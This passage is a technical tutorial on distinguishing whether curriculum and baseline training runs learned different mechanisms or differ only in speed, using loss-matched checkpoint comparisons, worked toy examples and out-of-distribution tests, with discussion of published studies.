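# How to tell whether two trained networks learned different mechanisms

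## What it means for two runs to learn different mechanisms

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a class label. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program feeds the network some examples, computes the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct ones) and shifts the weights in a direction that lowers it. A run is one training of a network, from its random starting weights to the end, and a checkpoint is the weights saved at one step. Most runs draw their examples in random order, but some use a curriculum, which is a chosen order, often from easy to hard.

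To study a curriculum's effect, researchers compare the curriculum run with a baseline run that uses the same architecture and the same data in random order. Suppose the two networks behave differently at step 10,000. The curriculum network may have learned a different mechanism, meaning a different internal computation from input to output. Or both networks may pass through the same solutions, with the curriculum network further along, so that the baseline at step 15,000 will look just like the curriculum network at step 10,000. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing the networks only at step 10,000.

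*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to sort eight stimuli into two classes. A single feature gives the right class for six of the stimuli (the rule) and the wrong class for the other two (the exceptions). Some of the networks had a curriculum that introduced the exceptions gradually. After 240 trials, 51.4% of the curriculum networks followed the rule plus the exceptions, compared with 41.3% of the networks without a curriculum. But the networks without a curriculum were also moving toward the rule plus the exceptions. Their accuracy passed 60% after a median of 48 trials on rule stimuli and 144 on exceptions, so more trials might have closed the gap.

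Rubruck and colleagues make the stronger claim that a network that discards a feature early gets only weak gradients from it afterwards, so the feature is hard to recover, and that the curriculum helps with the recovery. Inside the curriculum networks, the two exceptions did end up further apart than in the baseline, while the separation along the rule was about the same. But that measurement also comes from trial 240 in both groups, so it doesn't establish whether the baseline networks would recover the feature later or never. The difference would be one of mechanism only if they never recovered it.

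### Three senses of "the same solution"

Two networks can match in three increasingly strong senses. They can give equal outputs on the training distribution, give equal outputs on every possible input, or carry out the same internal computation.

A toy task keeps these apart. Each image shows one coloured shape. In training, every image is either a red circle, with label 1, or a blue square, with label 0. Colour predicts the label perfectly and so does shape, so the training data give no reason to prefer one cue to the other. Write c = 1 for red and 0 for blue, and s = 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. Here are four networks that all reach zero training error:

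| Image | In training? | Colour network: c | Shape network: s | Conjunction network: max(0, c + s − 1) | Veto network: s − max(0, s − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two networks that give the same outputs on every training input can still give different outputs on other inputs. The colour network and the shape network, for example, differ on every input outside training.

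The conjunction network and the veto network give the same outputs on all four images but compute them differently. In the conjunction network, a single hidden unit, the max term, becomes active only when the image is both red and circular, and the output copies that unit. The veto network passes the shape straight to the output, and its hidden unit cancels the answer when red is missing. When the hidden unit is switched off in each, the conjunction network outputs 0 for every image, while the veto network becomes the shape network. No test that uses only the intact networks' inputs and outputs could have found this difference.

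Both problems arise in real networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations (a layer's activations over a set of inputs). It also warns that two networks may agree closely on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. Inferring a difference from outputs is safer. If two networks' outputs clearly differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

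### The two hypotheses, stated exactly

Let A(t) be the curriculum run's checkpoint at step t, and let B(t) be the baseline run's. Let φ be a description, meaning a rule that takes a checkpoint and returns what we choose to record about it, such as its accuracy on red squares or the activations of its third layer.

The speed-only hypothesis is that there is an increasing function τ such that

φ(A(t)) = φ(B(τ(t))) for every step t.

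Suppose a function τ maps each step of the curriculum run to the baseline step with a matching solution. If τ(10,000) = 15,000, the curriculum run at step 10,000 matches the baseline at step 15,000. The different-mechanism hypothesis is that no such τ exists, so the two runs' solutions do not line up however one stretches or compresses the baseline's training time. In practice, "matching" has to mean "as close as two baseline runs that differ only in their random seed", because even those never match exactly.

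Both hypotheses depend on the choice of φ, and some choices determine the answer before any experiment. If φ is only the loss, and both loss curves fall smoothly over the same range, then pairing steps with equal loss always gives a suitable τ, so loss curves alone can never refute the speed-only hypothesis. If φ is the full list of weights, no τ will ever exist, because renumbering the hidden units changes the list without changing the computation. A useful φ contains more detail than the loss but less than the full list of weights.

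No τ can match two runs that acquire the same skills in different orders. Suppose the curriculum run in the toy task comes to use shape before colour, and the baseline colour before shape. The curriculum run then passes through a state, "shape but not colour", that the baseline never enters. Conversely, if φ records only which skills a network has so far, and each skill stays once it has appeared, then some τ always matches two runs that acquire the same skills one at a time in the same order.

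The definition requires two runs to match along the whole training path, not only at the end. In Rubruck and colleagues' rule-and-exception experiments, the curriculum networks' average accuracy on exceptions fell early to 0.217, because the networks applied the rule to everything. Without a curriculum, the average never fell below 0.440, or 0.342 when each network's own lowest accuracy in the first half of training is averaged instead. The curriculum networks therefore appear to have passed through a state that the baseline networks skipped, which would contradict the strict speed-only hypothesis. Both groups might still reach the same final solution, so someone interested only in the finished networks should compare only late checkpoints and state that restriction.

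*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of τ for image classifiers. If one run moves along exactly the same path as another at twice the speed, a step-by-step distance between them is still above zero, so the paper replaces the step count with a measure of progress. It uses the shortest path from "ignorance" (equal probability for every class) to "truth" (certainty about every correct label). A checkpoint's progress, from 0 to 1, is the position on that path closest to its predictions. The distance between two runs is the gap between their predictions at equal progress, averaged over all progress values.

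Mao and colleagues applied this to 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Optimizer and regularization barely changed the path. Larger networks followed a path similar to that of smaller networks with like architectures, "just faster". Different architectures followed distinguishable paths. The procedure can therefore find runs either similar or different, as a useful test should. But φ here is the predictions on training images, so the colour network and the shape network from the table would come out identical.

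In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) got two different answers from one set of runs. They trained language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on a fixed set of text samples, either in random order or sorted by one of three linguistic scores: the age at which people acquire the words, word frequency, and the variety of verbs. At 1 billion parameters they compared only random order and verb variety. For the smallest models, they summarized each checkpoint by 14 statistics, mostly of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts checkpoints into a few phases and estimates how runs move between them. All orders shared the same five phases but spent different amounts of time in each, so at this level of description the curricula appear to change only the timing of training phases.

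The results of grammar tests at the end of training look less like a difference in speed. The verb-variety order raised accuracy on one type of wh-question by about 9 percentage points on average (with no benefit at 410 million parameters), and the frequency order lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers by about 14. Accuracy on most other phenomena changed little. A run that was only ahead should be ahead on everything the models were still learning, so the uneven results are evidence against a difference in speed alone. The evidence is weak, because the comparison is at equal step counts and the smallest random-order models got worse late in training. The shared map is also inconclusive. Elgaar and Amiri argue that truly different trajectories would have produced a separate transition structure for each order, but a five-state model fitted jointly to coarse statistics could miss a lot.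 In the toy task, a switch from colour to shape might not change such statistics at all.

### Why speed is a live explanation

The best-understood theories of curriculum learning are mostly about training speed. In an early result, *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018) proved that, for linear regression, the expected progress from one training step falls as the example's difficulty rises. Difficulty here means the loss that the best possible model still has on the example. In the paper's image networks, curricula always sped up early training but only sometimes improved final accuracy.

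Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, went further and solved the whole course of training for a simple model. A "teacher" network labels inputs and a "student" network learns from the labels, each with a single layer. Typically half of the input components affect the label and the rest are noise. An example is easy if the variance of its noise, Δ, is small. In online learning, where the student sees each example once and then discards it, a few numbers describe the student completely when the inputs are large: R, the overlap of its relevant weights with the teacher's; Q_r, the squared size of its relevant weights; and Q_i, the squared size of its weights on the noise. With T for the squared size of the teacher's weights,

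accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin( R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)) ).

With well-chosen settings, easy-first order beats random order throughout training. The benefit is one of speed, with minimal effect on where performance eventually settles.

The benefit of a curriculum disappears in standard networks that store their examples and replay them until training converges. The loss in this model is convex, so it has exactly one minimum. The location of that minimum depends only on the last batch of data, so the order of the earlier data has no effect on the result. To restore a curriculum effect, Saglietti and colleagues had to add a penalty that ties the weights of the later phase to those of the earlier one.

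The accuracy formula also implies that two students can get the same score with different solutions, even in a one-layer model. Suppose one student ignores the noise entirely but learns the relevant part imperfectly, with R/√(TQ_r) = 0.8, and another learns the relevant part exactly but has noise weights with Q_i = 0.5625·Q_r. Both score 79.5% on hard inputs (Δ = 1). On noise-free inputs, the first still scores 79.5%, while the second scores 100%.

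Later theory has mostly kept the emphasis on speed. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) finds that practicing the components of a task before the whole task leads to faster learning and more robustness to noise. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) finds that in a one-layer setting, easy-to-hard order becomes optimal once the learning rate is tuned along with it, so a poorly tuned comparison can misstate even the speed effect. At a more realistic scale, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a largely consistent order across language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models from different families and with different training data. This is the pattern we would expect if runs differed only in speed.

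None of this shows that curricula change only speed. A convex model has one optimum, so it could not have produced two final mechanisms, whether or not deep networks can. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyse a model that can have two. An agent learns by trial and error to choose an action near a target, with an effort penalty for large actions. If the reward gives useful feedback at any distance, learning is fast and a curriculum hardly matters. If the agent is rewarded only near the target and the effort penalty is present, a second optimum can appear close to doing nothing. An agent that starts near this optimum stays there, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. A curriculum that starts with wide exploration temporarily removes the second optimum, then narrows the exploration once the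 agent is far enough away not to get stuck there. In this case the baseline never reaches the curriculum run's solution, so τ does not exist.

The same model has an intermediate case, with sparse reward and no effort cost. There is only one optimum, but in the simplest version the time to reach it grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance. A τ therefore exists in theory, but it can be far longer than any training budget, and we can't tell from a finite run whether an agent is stuck or extremely slow. Vastola and colleagues speculate that supervised learning, where every example carries a correct label, is closer to the easy case with informative feedback.

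### Sensitivity and specificity

A signature is a measurable property, such as accuracy on red squares, that we expect to differ when the mechanisms differ. It "fires" when the difference between two runs exceeds the variation between random seeds. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the mechanisms differ, and its specificity is the probability that it does not fire when only speed differs.

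It is easy for a test to be sensitive or specific, but harder for it to be both. Comparing raw weights never misses a difference, but has no specificity. Comparing loss curves after re-timing almost never gives a false alarm, but has no sensitivity. Klabunde and colleagues set a similar standard for measures of representation, which should ignore all transformations that leave two representations equivalent and detect all others.

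Estimating the two rates requires pairs of runs already known to differ only in speed, and pairs known to have learned different mechanisms. For a speed-only pair, one can use the example from Mao and colleagues and check whether the signature appears when a run is compared with a copy of itself that has every second checkpoint removed. This requires no extra training. For a different-mechanism pair in the toy task, one can train one network on grey shapes and another on shapeless patches of colour. Both should then label red circles and blue squares correctly, the first by shape and the second by colour.

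If more pairs of runs differ only in speed than in mechanism, a signature with low specificity can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, suppose 20 of 100 pairs differ in mechanism and 80 differ only in speed. A signature with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity flags 18 of the 20 and also 32 of the 80, so only 36% of the flagged pairs differ in mechanism. With 95% specificity, it flags only 4 of the 80, and that share rises to 82%.

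## Comparing runs at equal loss instead of equal step count

Researchers can control for training speed by comparing checkpoints with the same loss, whatever their step counts. Any remaining difference needs an explanation other than speed.

### The matching procedure

The procedure needs a reference set, which is a fixed set of examples from the same distribution as the full training data. Neither run trains on it. A checkpoint's reference loss, L, is its average loss on that set. For a curriculum run A and a baseline run B, the steps are:

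1. Compute the reference loss of every saved checkpoint in both runs.
2. Pair each curriculum checkpoint A(t) with the first baseline checkpoint that has an equal or lower reference loss. The step of that baseline checkpoint is m(t) = min{ s : L(B(s)) ≤ L(A(t)) }.
3. Measure the signature on both checkpoints of each pair.
4. Plot the signature against reference loss, with one curve for each run.

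The function m is a candidate for τ, the re-timing that the speed-only hypothesis requires. If the description φ includes the reference loss and the baseline's loss falls steadily, m is the only candidate and we don't need to search for others, because any other τ would pair checkpoints with different losses.

Small errors in the evaluation code would shift every pair of checkpoints matched by loss. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which compares two implementations of the same training job, begins by checking that both give the same loss for the same weights on the same data. That check is worth copying whenever the two runs used different code.

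### A worked example

In the toy task of coloured shapes, the signature is the share of images a network labels by shape when shape and colour suggest different labels. The table gives invented results for a baseline run and two possible curriculum runs, case A and case B.

| Reference loss | Baseline step | Baseline follows shape | Curriculum step | Case A follows shape | Case B follows shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
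| 0.60 | 4,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 55% |
| 0.40 | 8,000 | 45% | 4,000 | 45% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 16,000 | 70% | 8,000 | 70% | 85% |

At step 4,000, the baseline follows shape on 20% of these images, and the curriculum run does so on 45% (case A) or 75% (case B). The curriculum run has a loss of 0.40 at that step, which the baseline reaches only at step 8,000. Comparing the runs at that loss reduces the curriculum run's lead from 25 points to 0 in case A and from 55 points to 30 in case B. In both cases, the lead at step 4,000 looks like evidence that the curriculum changed which cue the network uses, but that comparison doesn't account for the curriculum run's lower loss.

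Of the 55-point gap in case B, 25 points come from a difference in training speed, because the baseline itself gains that much as its loss falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The other 30 points remain when the losses are equal.

In case A, the speed-only hypothesis fits every number in the table, with m(t) = 2t. In case B it fails because the curriculum run has a shape percentage of 55% at a loss of 0.60, and the baseline never has both values at the same step. The baseline reaches 55% at some point between steps 8,000 and 16,000, but by then its loss is below 0.40. If φ recorded only the shape percentage, some τ would still fit case B.

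The matched gap in case B shrinks from 35 points to 30 and then to 15 as the loss falls. The two runs may eventually reach the same final solution by different routes, but only longer training could show whether they do.

### Why a run's own training loss cannot serve

The training loss logged at each step is unreliable for matching runs with different curricula, because it is an average over the current batch and a curriculum changes what the batches contain. For example, suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on easy examples and 0.8 on hard ones. With equal numbers of each in random order, its logged loss would be about 0.5. In an easy-first curriculum, the same network's logged loss would be 0.2 during the easy phase and 0.8 during the hard phase.

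*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports large spikes in the training loss of its curriculum runs, which may have occurred because sorting made the examples within each batch too similar. To test whether the spikes did harm, the paper divides the loss at each step by the lowest loss at any earlier step. Among the curricula, this ratio had no significant negative correlation with the gain in benchmark performance over random order on any of three data sets, although in random-order training one would expect high ratios to go with poor results.

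Training loss can rank two runs in the wrong order. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) compares ordinary language models with models that had an extra meta-learning objective, which, like a curriculum, changes what the training loss measures. For one model size, the meta-learning run had lower training loss after 6,000 steps (3.67 against 4.14) but higher perplexity on separate text (114 against 80). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better.

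Evaluating a network on a separate reference set during training slows the run, which can be avoided by evaluating the saved checkpoints afterwards.

### Noisy curves and curves that turn back up

Reference losses fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint, which biases the pairing rule toward partners from too early in training. The first baseline checkpoint to fall below a given loss may do so by luck. A larger reference set reduces part of the noise. It also helps to average the loss over neighbouring checkpoints, or to accept a partner only if the next two or three checkpoints stay at or below the same loss.

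Widely spaced checkpoints cause the opposite error. Suppose the only baseline checkpoints near a loss of 0.40 are at 0.44 and 0.38, where the network follows shape on 40% and 50% of the conflicting images. The rule pairs the curriculum checkpoint at 0.40 with the baseline checkpoint at 0.38. In case A, this creates a false gap of 5 points between the curriculum network's 45% and the baseline's 50%. Interpolating between the two baseline checkpoints gives about 47% at a loss of 0.40, which reduces the gap to 2 points.

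Loss usually falls fastest at the start, so early checkpoints need to be closer together. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) gives a convenient schedule of 222 checkpoints per run, with spacing that grows linearly from 100 steps at the beginning to 25,000 steps at step 1 million.

Loss sometimes falls and then rises again, as it did for Elgaar and Amiri's smaller random-order models. A baseline like this has two checkpoints at the same loss, one on the way down and one on the way up. The pairing rule always selects the earlier one, so the late part of the run needs its own comparison. The two baseline checkpoints are also worth comparing with each other, because if their signatures differ, loss does not determine the signature even within one run.

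A single pair of checkpoints is also not enough. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) measures the effect of training on algebra before combinatorics rather than the reverse, with a checkpoint every 13 steps. The effect crossed zero three times within one run, and the paper treats the first two crossings as real and the last as noise. The effect of training order changed sign during training for all four pairs of skills that the paper tracked this closely. These comparisons are at equal steps, so differences in learning speed may have caused some of the reversals. Even so, the sign found at a single checkpoint would have depended on which checkpoint was chosen.

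### Evidence that runs share a path

Matching on loss works best if runs follow a common path and loss shows how far along it each run is. The image-classifier experiments by Mao and colleagues support both assumptions. Their measure of progress correlated closely with training error (R² = 0.95) and test error (R² = 0.88), and they note that training error would have aligned the runs about as well. When they mapped about 150,000 checkpoints by the distances between the checkpoints' predictions, three coordinates captured 76% of the structure, and the leading coordinate roughly tracked the loss. Even networks that had first fitted random labels soon joined the same path.

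The runs were less alike on test images, where three coordinates captured 63%. None of the experiments used a curriculum, so they make it plausible that curriculum runs share a path but don't test it.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. When they plotted predictions of individual tokens against overall perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. Perplexity also predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size.

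An experiment by Xia and colleagues shows how a difference in learning speed can look like a difference in what models learn. They generated texts to which a small model assigns a higher probability than a large one does. During training, these texts became steadily more probable under the 125-million-parameter model and less probable under most of the larger ones, so the models seemed to be learning in opposite directions. But under the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the texts first became more probable and then less. The researchers conclude that all the models go through the same early stage, which the smallest never leaves.

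### Loss-to-loss curves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested on a much larger scale whether equal loss means equal results. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they plotted each model's loss on one data set against its loss on another. The points from one training setup followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test,

where L_val is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

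Here the matching procedure uses benchmark loss as the signature. A change that only speeds up training moves a model further along the same curve, while one that alters what the model has learned by the time it reaches a given loss puts it on a different curve.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Model size, context length, learning rate, schedule and weight decay had almost no effect. Architecture also had almost no effect, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently.

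The agreement is looser for single pairs of models. After training on about 8 billion tokens of the same educational web text, a Mamba and a Llama model, each with about 420 million parameters, both had a validation loss of 2.90 on that text. Their losses on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were 5.27 and 5.73. Two similar models trained on another corpus, The Pile, both had a validation loss of 2.75, and their ARC-Easy losses were closer, at 6.07 and 5.96. Models with equal loss have similar benchmark results on average, but they can still differ on a single benchmark even when neither was trained with a curriculum.

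It's unclear whether a curriculum shifts a run off the baseline's curve. By the end of training, both runs have seen the same data, which suggests a shared curve. But a mid-run checkpoint has in effect trained on a different mixture, and changing the mixture shifted the curve most. Elgaar and Amiri's frequency order, for instance, put more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late. A curriculum run could therefore leave the baseline's curve in the middle of training and return to it by the end. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not vary data order, so their results don't show whether this happens.

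Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the general pattern "perplexity-capability correspondence" and adopt it as a working assumption for choosing between model designs. They apply it only when the training data stay fixed, and expect research on data to need other techniques. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception that doesn't involve changing the data. In work from 2024, models that gained layers during training, with the new layers initialized from old ones, had a markedly different relation between perplexity and downstream accuracy.

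### Equal loss with different solutions

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) set out to produce networks with the same loss but different abilities. They trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known rules, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train each model until its loss was close to that minimum. To measure what else the models had learned, they froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its activations to identify hidden grammatical categories.

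| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained models have the same architecture and almost the same loss, yet they differ by about 7 points on both tasks. The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. Its "activations" are the correct probabilities for the masked word, which are less useful for the grammatical tasks than an ordinary network's intermediate activations.

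The paper also analyses a case where the two mechanisms are known exactly. Each input is a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one of them masked, and the network must identify the masked bracket. One solution uses two hidden units to compute the difference between the numbers of visible opening and closing brackets. If there is an extra closing bracket, the masked one must be an opening bracket. Another solution gets the same answers by combining many random hidden units. Both solutions have zero loss, but only the counting units compute the quantity needed for a second task, measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings.

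Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the flattest zero-loss solution (roughly, the one whose loss is least sensitive to small changes in the weights) transfers to this second task with high probability. They also prove that the random noise in ordinary training pushes networks toward flatter solutions once the loss has reached its minimum. So a network can keep changing after its loss has converged. In two of their experiments, accuracy on a downstream task rose by 1.6% and 4.0% after the pretraining loss had converged.

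These cases are deliberately extreme. The adversarial model was trained with an extra objective meant to damage its downstream performance, and the differences were clearest near the lowest possible loss, which large language models trained on natural text do not approach. The cases show that models with equal loss can learn different solutions, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

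More recent work on natural text suggests that models with similar pretraining losses can perform differently downstream. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It found such differences in three of five groups of models, and in some groups a model with a better pretraining loss did worse downstream. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who used a narrower range of weight decay and tested models without further training, while the plasticity study is about how well models adapt to further training.

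*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares methods that save memory during pretraining by restricting weights or their updates to a simpler form, and it measures how well the loss predicts downstream performance. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions from perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.873 with the actual results. Adding eight measures of the networks' geometry and internal structure raised it to 0.913. Most of the variation in downstream results thus follows the loss, which is why comparing runs at equal steps is misleading. A change of mechanism could show up in the remaining variation, but differences in weight decay or training method can also produce it, so the runs have to be the same in everything except the order of the data.

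### What recent curriculum studies hold equal

Most curriculum studies of language-model pretraining from 2025 and 2026 compare models at equal steps, tokens or compute rather than at equal loss. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) compares models at equal token counts, and after 75 billion tokens its curriculum model had a slightly lower perplexity than the ordinary one (12.60 against 12.66). *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) presents curricula mainly as a way to speed up training.

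*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares a baseline with a curriculum that mixes short synthetic copying exercises into ordinary text and phases them out during training. At equal compute, the baseline had lower perplexity on held-out text at all three model sizes, from 130 million to 1 billion parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew. If the curriculum models are also weaker at something else, that may only reflect their higher loss rather than a different mechanism.

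Where such studies have kept their intermediate checkpoints, researchers could redo the comparison at matched loss for the price of evaluating them.

### Equal averages with unequal parts

The reference loss is an average, so two networks can have the same reference loss but different losses on individual examples. Suppose half of the reference set is easy and half is hard. A network with a loss of 0.1 on the easy half and 0.7 on the hard half has a reference loss of 0.4, and so does a network with a loss of 0.4 on both halves. An easy-first curriculum could well produce the first network.

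When runs are matched on loss, the choice of reference set can decide which one appears to be ahead. *What Should Data Teach?* compares models that received the same warm-up data in different orders. The order with the best overall perplexity (7.669, against 7.702 for the reverse order) had the worst perplexity on web text (41.42 against 41.28). These differences are under half a percent, so they could be no larger than the variation between seeds.

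The remedy is to record the loss separately for each kind of example, such as each text source or difficulty level, and repeat the matching with each loss. If the signature gap persists whichever loss is used, the choice of reference set probably did not cause it. If no baseline checkpoint comes close to the curriculum checkpoint on all the losses at once, that is already evidence against the speed-only hypothesis, as long as baseline runs with different seeds do match each other on all of them.

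### When the loss stops measuring progress

Small networks that learn arithmetic, such as addition modulo a prime number, sometimes fit all their training examples early and become accurate on new examples only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. In between, the training loss stays close to zero while the network goes from memorizing the examples to using a general method. Matching runs by training loss could therefore pair a checkpoint that has memorized with one that has generalized. A researcher might then conclude that the two runs learned different mechanisms, when they make the same transition at different times.

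A held-out reference set fixes much of this, because held-out loss is high before the transition and low after it. Held-out loss can also rise while the network memorizes, so the precautions for non-monotone curves apply. If it is flat too, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments after convergence, the researcher has to match the runs on both loss and another quantity that still changes, such as accuracy on a downstream task. That quantity can't also be the signature, because matching the runs on it would force the gap between them to zero.

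### When one run never reaches the other's loss

If the curriculum run reaches a loss of 0.25 but the baseline levels off at 0.30, the curriculum checkpoints below 0.30 have no baseline checkpoints at the same loss. Extrapolating the baseline's curve would assume what the comparison is meant to test. The matched comparison should cover only the losses that both runs reach, with the unmatched part of the curve shown separately. The baseline can also be the run that reaches the lower loss. *Beyond Random Sampling* notes that ordering text by perplexity puts noisy, low-quality samples at the end, which can hold back the last stage of training.

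Training the slower run for longer may close the gap. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the runs differ in more than speed, but the slower run may still be learning extremely slowly rather than stuck, as in the sparse-reward model of Vastola and colleagues.

Matched checkpoints can also differ for reasons unrelated to mechanism. They come from different points in the learning-rate schedule, which *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows strongly shapes the loss curve. The curriculum checkpoint has also just trained on one kind of data, and its optimizer still carries averages of recent gradients. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that curriculum experiments rarely separate the effect of data order from that of the optimizer's state, and suggests swapping the curricula while keeping the optimizer state fixed.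 A check that takes less compute is to train both checkpoints on the same short stretch of randomly ordered data, at the same learning rate, and measure the signature again. If the gap vanishes within a few hundred steps, it probably reflected the most recent training data.

### The speed-only control

Before applying the procedure to a curriculum, a researcher can test it on two runs that differ only in speed, such as the baseline and an accelerated copy of it. Halving the copy's step numbers relabels the checkpoint from step 8,000 as "step 4,000". In the worked example, the copy then follows shape on 45% of the conflicting images at "step 4,000" and the original on 20%, the same 25-point gap as in case A. Matching the checkpoints by loss should remove this gap. If one run keeps only the odd-numbered checkpoints and the other only the even-numbered ones, no checkpoint can be matched with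 itself.

This version mostly tests the pairing rule, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are so alike that even a comparison of raw weights would pass. A harder test of the signature takes the accelerated copy from a second baseline run with a different seed. Comparing raw weights fails this test, whereas the difference in a good signature stays within the normal variation between seeds.

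Matching runs by loss is hardest where the loss curve is flat, because checkpoints thousands of steps apart have practically the same loss. A signature that still changes between those checkpoints will flag two networks as different when they differ only in training time. Downstream accuracy would have done this in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Such a signature is usable only at losses above the plateau, or if the runs are also matched on another quantity.

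Variation among the baseline seeds also sets the threshold for a meaningful difference. The 30-point gap in case B is weak evidence if two baseline runs can differ by 25 points at a loss of 0.40, but much stronger evidence if they never differ by more than 5. With five baseline runs and five curriculum runs, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten get the curriculum label. If the order of the data made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance, or about 0.4%, that all five curriculum runs would follow shape more often than every baseline run at that loss.

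## Tests on inputs outside the training distribution

Comparing runs at the same loss accounts for much of the difference in learning speed, but it can't distinguish networks that use different mechanisms and give the same answers on inputs like those in training, such as the colour and shape networks in the toy task. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs, such as red squares and blue circles, from a different distribution than the training data.

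### From different outputs to different mechanisms

The argument from an OOD test to a difference in mechanism has three premises:

1. The curriculum and baseline networks have the same loss and give nearly the same outputs on in-distribution inputs.
2. They give different outputs on some OOD inputs.
3. Two networks that carry out the same computation on the same input give the same output.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that the networks compute different functions, so they cannot be performing the same computation. Premise 1 rules out the less interesting explanation that one network is better at the task.

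Premise 3 is true only if "the same computation" includes the exact weights, and by that standard networks trained from any two seeds differ. If the mechanism is described more coarsely, for example as "labels the image by its shape", two networks can share it and still disagree about an ambiguous shape because their thresholds differ slightly. An out-of-distribution difference between two networks is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only if it is larger than the differences between baseline seeds.

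The argument also has a gap, because it compares two checkpoints while the speed-only hypothesis is about whole training runs. Two networks that compute different functions may be at different stages of the same training path. Matching them on loss doesn't rule this out, because performance outside the training distribution can lag behind performance within it.

### OOD skill that lags

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small language models to turn statements into yes/no questions. English does this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because finding the main auxiliary requires knowing the structure of the sentence. A linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first, would give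 "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training, but only the hierarchical rule did so for the test sentences outside the training distribution.

In-distribution accuracy levelled off early, but out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy kept rising long afterwards. Researchers watching only in-distribution accuracy would have stopped training when OOD accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, was still below 40%. With longer training, the average reached about 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect. Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail at this kind of generalization. Murty and colleagues attribute that conclusion largely to stopping training too soon.

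Plotting each checkpoint's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy can show whether two runs differ by more than timing. Suppose a baseline run moves through (60%, 5%), (90%, 10%) and (100%, 20%), then climbs to (100%, 80%), with in-distribution accuracy listed first. A curriculum checkpoint at (100%, 80%) is 60 points of OOD accuracy ahead of the first baseline checkpoint with the same in-distribution accuracy, but the baseline reaches the same point later in training. If the curriculum run instead has a checkpoint at (90%, 80%), no re-timing can match the two runs, because the baseline never has that combination.

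A gap in out-of-distribution accuracy at a single in-distribution accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than a run with checkpoints that lie off the baseline's entire curve. But the baseline has to train long enough to complete its curve. If it had stopped at (100%, 20%), both curriculum checkpoints would have seemed to lie off the curve.

### Effective robustness

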